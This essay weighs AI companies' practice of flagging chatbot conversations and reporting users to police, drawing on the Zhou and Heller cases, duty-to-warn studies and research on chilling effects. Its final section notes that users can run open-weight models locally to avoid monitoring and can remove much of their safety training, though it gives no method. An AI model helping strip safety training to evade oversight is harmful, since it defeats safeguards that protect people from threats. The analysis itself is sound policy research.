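Deputies went to check that she was safe. She told them that he had kept contacting her after the breakup, and she had saved screenshots of threatening messages from numbers generated by apps. Detectives compared the messages with the chats and found details that pointed to Zhou. Lopez writes that she hadn't reported him herself because she still had feelings for him and hoped he wouldn't go further.

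Zhou spent two days in jail and was released on a $100,000 bond. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge withheld adjudication, accepting the plea without entering a formal conviction, and gave Zhou eight years of probation. For the first two years Zhou must wear a GPS ankle monitor. He must also complete a program for abusers and have a mental health evaluation. He may not own weapons or contact the woman, who approved the deal.

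The logs that police saw apparently contained Zhou's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes the Palm Beach Post as reporting this, and a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), gives the same account. Both attribute it to the deputy who reviewed the logs, so the second report doesn't independently confirm the first. The account does match the complaint from the Brazilian farmer's lawyer that OpenAI handed over questions without answers.

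ChatGPT's replies could have shown whether it urged Zhou to get help, played along, or asked the questions that drew out the details. The deputy thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning instead of "vague emotional outbursts", but his judgment would be easier to trust if he had read both sides of the conversation. The missing replies mattered less in this case because the woman's phone held threats that Zhou had sent to a real person.

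The guilty plea doesn't establish whether he would have killed her, because none of the three charges required prosecutors to prove that he would have carried out the plan. His lawyer said that he owned no guns, was not a violent person and had been going through a mental health episode. Either way, he was stalking and threatening a woman who hadn't gone to the police, and the report led to an order that he leave her alone.

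### Anthropic's report on Carli Heller

According to the arrest report, Carli Heller told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and she sent another message at 1:07 the next morning (IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years After Anthropic Reported Her Claude* (2026)). In the second message, she mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance" (Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026)). Also according to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly on the case.

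Deputies detained her at home without incident. On September 30, prosecutors filed a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, and booking records list a $10,000 bond. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2. No plea, dismissal or verdict appears to have become public since then.

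Her remark that she used AI like a diary could matter in court. The law she is charged under makes it a crime to send or transmit a written threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", according to the Florida Senate's *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury*. A private paper diary would hardly fit that description. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that a Florida appeals court upheld a man's conviction that year for a threat on Facebook, and noted that he could have put his thoughts in a private journal instead. The law was narrower then, and required the threat to reach the person threatened or a family member.

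Prosecutors can argue that Claude isn't a private diary because Anthropic's staff may read flagged chats. That argument would make a message a crime partly because the company monitors it, and the same words might be legal in a program nobody else could read. The defense can answer that Heller never meant any person to see the messages. Nora, who also typed her threat to a chatbot, would rely on the same defense, although "I could kill him" is less clearly a threat than "I will kill him."

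The Zhou case involved an individual victim whom deputies could visit, protect and question, and evidence from outside the chat that would have been alarming even if Zhou had never used ChatGPT. The public record on Heller so far contains neither. Her alleged target was a building full of armed officers, who presumably already take precautions against attacks. A new gun would be strong corroboration, but her message alone doesn't establish that she had one.

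Anthropic may still have been right to report her. A mass shooter may not send threats to anyone beforehand, so a rule that required outside evidence would miss some of the worst attacks. But police can use such evidence to check a report before they arrest someone. In Nora's case, an officer could ask Paul whether she had contacted him. If he had heard nothing from her for months, talking to her would make more sense than arresting her.

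### Why arrests don't count attacks prevented

OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, concludes that the report on Zhou "plausibly prevented harm". That is a reasonable guess about one case, but it would be a mistake to count such cases as lives saved.

Police can arrest people who would never have attacked anyone, especially when the threat itself is the crime. In 2022 the sheriff's office that arrested Heller was criticized for arresting a boy, Daniel Marquez, over a text message he described as a joke to a friend, according to WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022). Counting arrests also misses successes. If an officer's visit leads a man to give his rifle to his brother and see a doctor, the report may have prevented a killing without an arrest.

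To measure what reports prevent, researchers would have to compare people whom a company reported to police with similar people whom it didn't. A California lawsuit may involve someone who wasn't reported. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed it the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. His logs allegedly named people he was targeting, and she alleges that OpenAI warned none of them. If a court finds this true, her experience would suggest what can happen without a report. But comparing him with one stalker who was reported wouldn't show the average effect of reporting, because the two may differ in many other ways.

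OpenAI's own records could support a better study. The company loosened its criteria for reporting users to police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so some users it banned in 2025 would have been reported under the 2026 rules. Independent researchers could use court records to compare later violence among those users with later violence among similar users reported in 2026. They would need to count violence the same way in both groups, because police keep a closer watch on people they have already visited and may catch more of their offenses.

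Even then, attacks may be too rare to give a clear answer. Suppose that 1% of the people OpenAI reports would otherwise attack someone, and that a report halves the risk. With the usual statistical tests, researchers would need about 4,700 reported users and as many comparable unreported ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 200 reports a quarter, OpenAI would take almost six years to report that many people. Stalking, assaults and repeated threats are more common, so a study could measure the effect of reports on those much sooner. Zhou's case suggests that reports may do much of their good in such cases.

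### What averted school attacks suggest

Research on school attacks is better evidence for early warnings than a list of arrests. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. The people who knew were mostly friends, classmates or siblings.

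A later Secret Service study, *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), examines 67 plots against American schools that were stopped between 2006 and 2018. Friends, classmates and other peers most often noticed the plotters' messages and remarks about their plans. Together, the two studies make it likely that some attackers reveal enough for others to intervene, and that stopping an attack often depends on someone who knows telling an adult.

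The best reason to expect referrals to police to prevent some attacks is that a chatbot company may receive a warning that no friend does. It might also receive a warning before friends do, since people could confide in a chatbot before they confide in anyone at school.

The school studies don't show how many attacks the reports prevented, though. Researchers chose the 67 plots because somebody had stopped them, so they can't know how many of the plotters would have backed out. A classmate's tip also differs from a classifier's flag, because the classmate knows the plotter and has heard hundreds of stupid remarks before deciding that this one was worth reporting. Adults can then ask the classmate what else the plotter said. OpenAI's reviewers start with many more remarks, made by strangers.

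If students expect every tip to end in an arrest, some will keep quiet to protect a friend they think is probably joking. A reporting system that sends police too readily could lose warnings from people, which have a better record so far than warnings from software.

### Edwards's study of duty-to-warn laws

Therapists have had duties to act on threats for decades, and one study suggests that those duties may have led to more homicides. After the *Tarasoff* decision, American states adopted different rules at different times. Some required therapists to warn or protect potential victims, some only allowed it, and others had no clear rule. The study, *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by the economist Griffin Edwards, used these differences to compare changes in homicide rates in states that adopted a rule with changes elsewhere over the same period.

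He estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. In a state with 400 homicides a year, that would be 20 more deaths. He compared each state with its own past, so long-standing differences in violence between states don't bias the estimate. He also accounted for national trends that affected every state alike.

Edwards proposed explanations that would also apply to chatbots. Patients who know that a therapist may report them might hide violent thoughts or stay away, and therapists who fear being sued might avoid patients who seem dangerous. In both cases, the people who most need treatment get less of it. A duty to warn can therefore save the intended victims in the cases therapists report and still cause more deaths overall.

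There is good reason to doubt the size of the estimate, because most killers aren't in therapy. If patients and people who would otherwise have been patients commit a tenth of all homicides (an invented share), a 5% rise in the total would mean that killings by this group had risen by half. A legal rule that many patients have never heard of seems unlikely to have such a large effect.

It is also unclear how much the laws changed what therapists did. In a survey that Daniel Givelber and colleagues published in 1984, many therapists outside California already believed that *Tarasoff* applied to them. A new law in their own state may therefore have changed their behavior only a little, and something else may explain part of the rise in homicides. Violence changed sharply in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times in different places. If a state passed a duty-to-warn law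 just before crack cocaine reached its cities, the law would appear to have caused the rise in homicides that followed.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon's *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) isn't about *Tarasoff*, but it raises a more technical objection. When states adopt a law in different years, the standard method uses some early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, which can distort the result if the law's effect changes over time. Researchers have since developed methods that avoid this problem, and a reanalysis using one of them would be more useful than further argument about the 5% figure.

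The study is weak evidence that reporting by chatbot companies would increase killings. It is more useful as a warning that a company will miss the harm Edwards had in mind if it looks only at the people it reported, because that harm comes from people who stopped talking.

### What people stopped searching for after 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about government surveillance of the internet. The news reached many people at once, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after it.

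Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then studied Google data on those terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them in trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for terms that were personally sensitive but unrelated to crime. People worried about surveillance may therefore avoid searches that are embarrassing but of no interest to police.

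Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracks visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Visits dropped abruptly in June 2013, by 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and the long-term trend turned downward. The comparison groups of articles didn't follow the same pattern. Even if interest in terrorism was gradually fading after the Boston Marathon bombing that April, that wouldn't easily explain such a sudden drop.

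Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia is legal and usually harmless, so most of the readers who stayed away were presumably ordinary people. Neither study can show whether any terrorists stayed away too.

How people search may be a poor guide to how they use chatbots, partly because someone writing to Claude at one in the morning may reveal a state of mind and not just an interest, as a search for "car bomb" does. The person writing to Claude has more to lose if somebody reads it, but may also be too upset to think about that.

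### What people withhold when someone may be listening

Experiments on medical confidentiality are closer to the case of someone who needs help. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's visit to 562 high school students in California. The students were randomly assigned to hear the doctor promise complete confidentiality, promise it with exceptions, or make no promise. A promise of either kind raised the share of students willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to 47%. But 72% of those who heard the complete promise were willing to come back, compared with 62% of those who heard the exceptions.

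The students were reacting to a recording, and real patients may behave differently. Still, the ten-point gap is probably the most useful number here because it isolates the effect of honestly explaining when confidentiality ends. An AI company that tells users clearly about reports to the police might expect some loss of this kind. This loss is a drawback of the reporting policy, but it doesn't justify hiding the policy from users.

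People may confide in software partly because they believe no person is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some thought software was running it, and others thought a person was. Those who thought it was software were less afraid to disclose personal things and showed their sadness more openly.

Monitoring deters only people who know about it, and many don't seem to. In 2025 Jabari Kwesi and colleagues published interviews with 21 Americans about using general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects those with a licensed therapist. Users who believe this have little reason to hold back, which leaves them especially exposed. They might become more guarded once they hear of a case like Heller's, after which Sheriff Carmine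 Marceno told the public that "you are never truly anonymous".

Those interviews can't show how many people keep quiet, and they took place before the arrests of 2026. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts that more aggressive reporting would almost certainly make people warier of ChatGPT. It offers this as a forecast, without data. A company could test it by showing a random group of users a plain notice about human review and police reports, then comparing how often the two groups bring up suicide, abuse or violent thoughts. (The company would have to count topics without having staff read the chats, or the test would add to the problem.)

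Even a small deterrent effect could matter because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal thoughts, which would be 150,000 people for the invented chatbot with 100 million users. Suppose that fear of the police silences 1% of them, or 1,500 people, and that for one in 500 of these the conversation would have led to help that saved their life. Three people would then die because of the monitoring, and the reports would have to prevent more than three killings to save lives overall. All of these rates except OpenAI's are guesses, and conversations with a chatbot can also make a crisis worse, in which case silence could be safer. But the calculation shows why judging monitoring requires considering the harm to people it deters as well as the number of dangerous people it catches.

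OpenAI probably still doesn't refer adult self-harm cases to the police, so much of this fear would be mistaken. But a frightened person can't be expected to know that. They will remember the news that a woman used a chatbot as a diary and deputies came to her home. They can easily miss the difference between a threat to others and a threat to oneself, especially if they are having both kinds of thoughts.

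### Moving to models that nobody monitors

Users who want to avoid monitoring can download an open-weight model, whose files are free to copy, and run it on their own computer with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. The conversation then never reaches a company. OpenAI released such models in August 2025, and the smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

No outside reviewer reads conversations with a local model or reports threats made in them. The model may still refuse a dangerous request because of its safety training, but users can remove much of that training, and no provider can ban them for it. Police with a warrant can still seize the computer and may find saved conversations on it, but they first need some other reason to suspect the owner.

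Reason's article raises a similar worry about foreign chatbots whose operators might ignore requests from US police. In both cases, monitoring would work best on people who don't try to avoid it, and a company that reports more aggressively could see fewer of the users it most wants to find.

No one knows how many people have moved to local models to avoid monitoring. Download counts don't help much, because people also run local models to save money, work offline, protect a client's files or tinker. The known criminal cases suggest that some dangerous people take few precautions. Zhou described his plans to ChatGPT for two months, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to the same company with a second account after it banned her. But such people are also more likely to be noticed, since someone who moved to a local model before writing anything alarming would never appear in a company's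 referrals.

Switching to a local model takes some skill and patience, which a person planning an attack over several months may have. Someone in a crisis is less likely to install one and may just close the laptop. If they already have a local model, they can write without fear that a stranger will read it. But no friend would get an alert, as one might through ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature.
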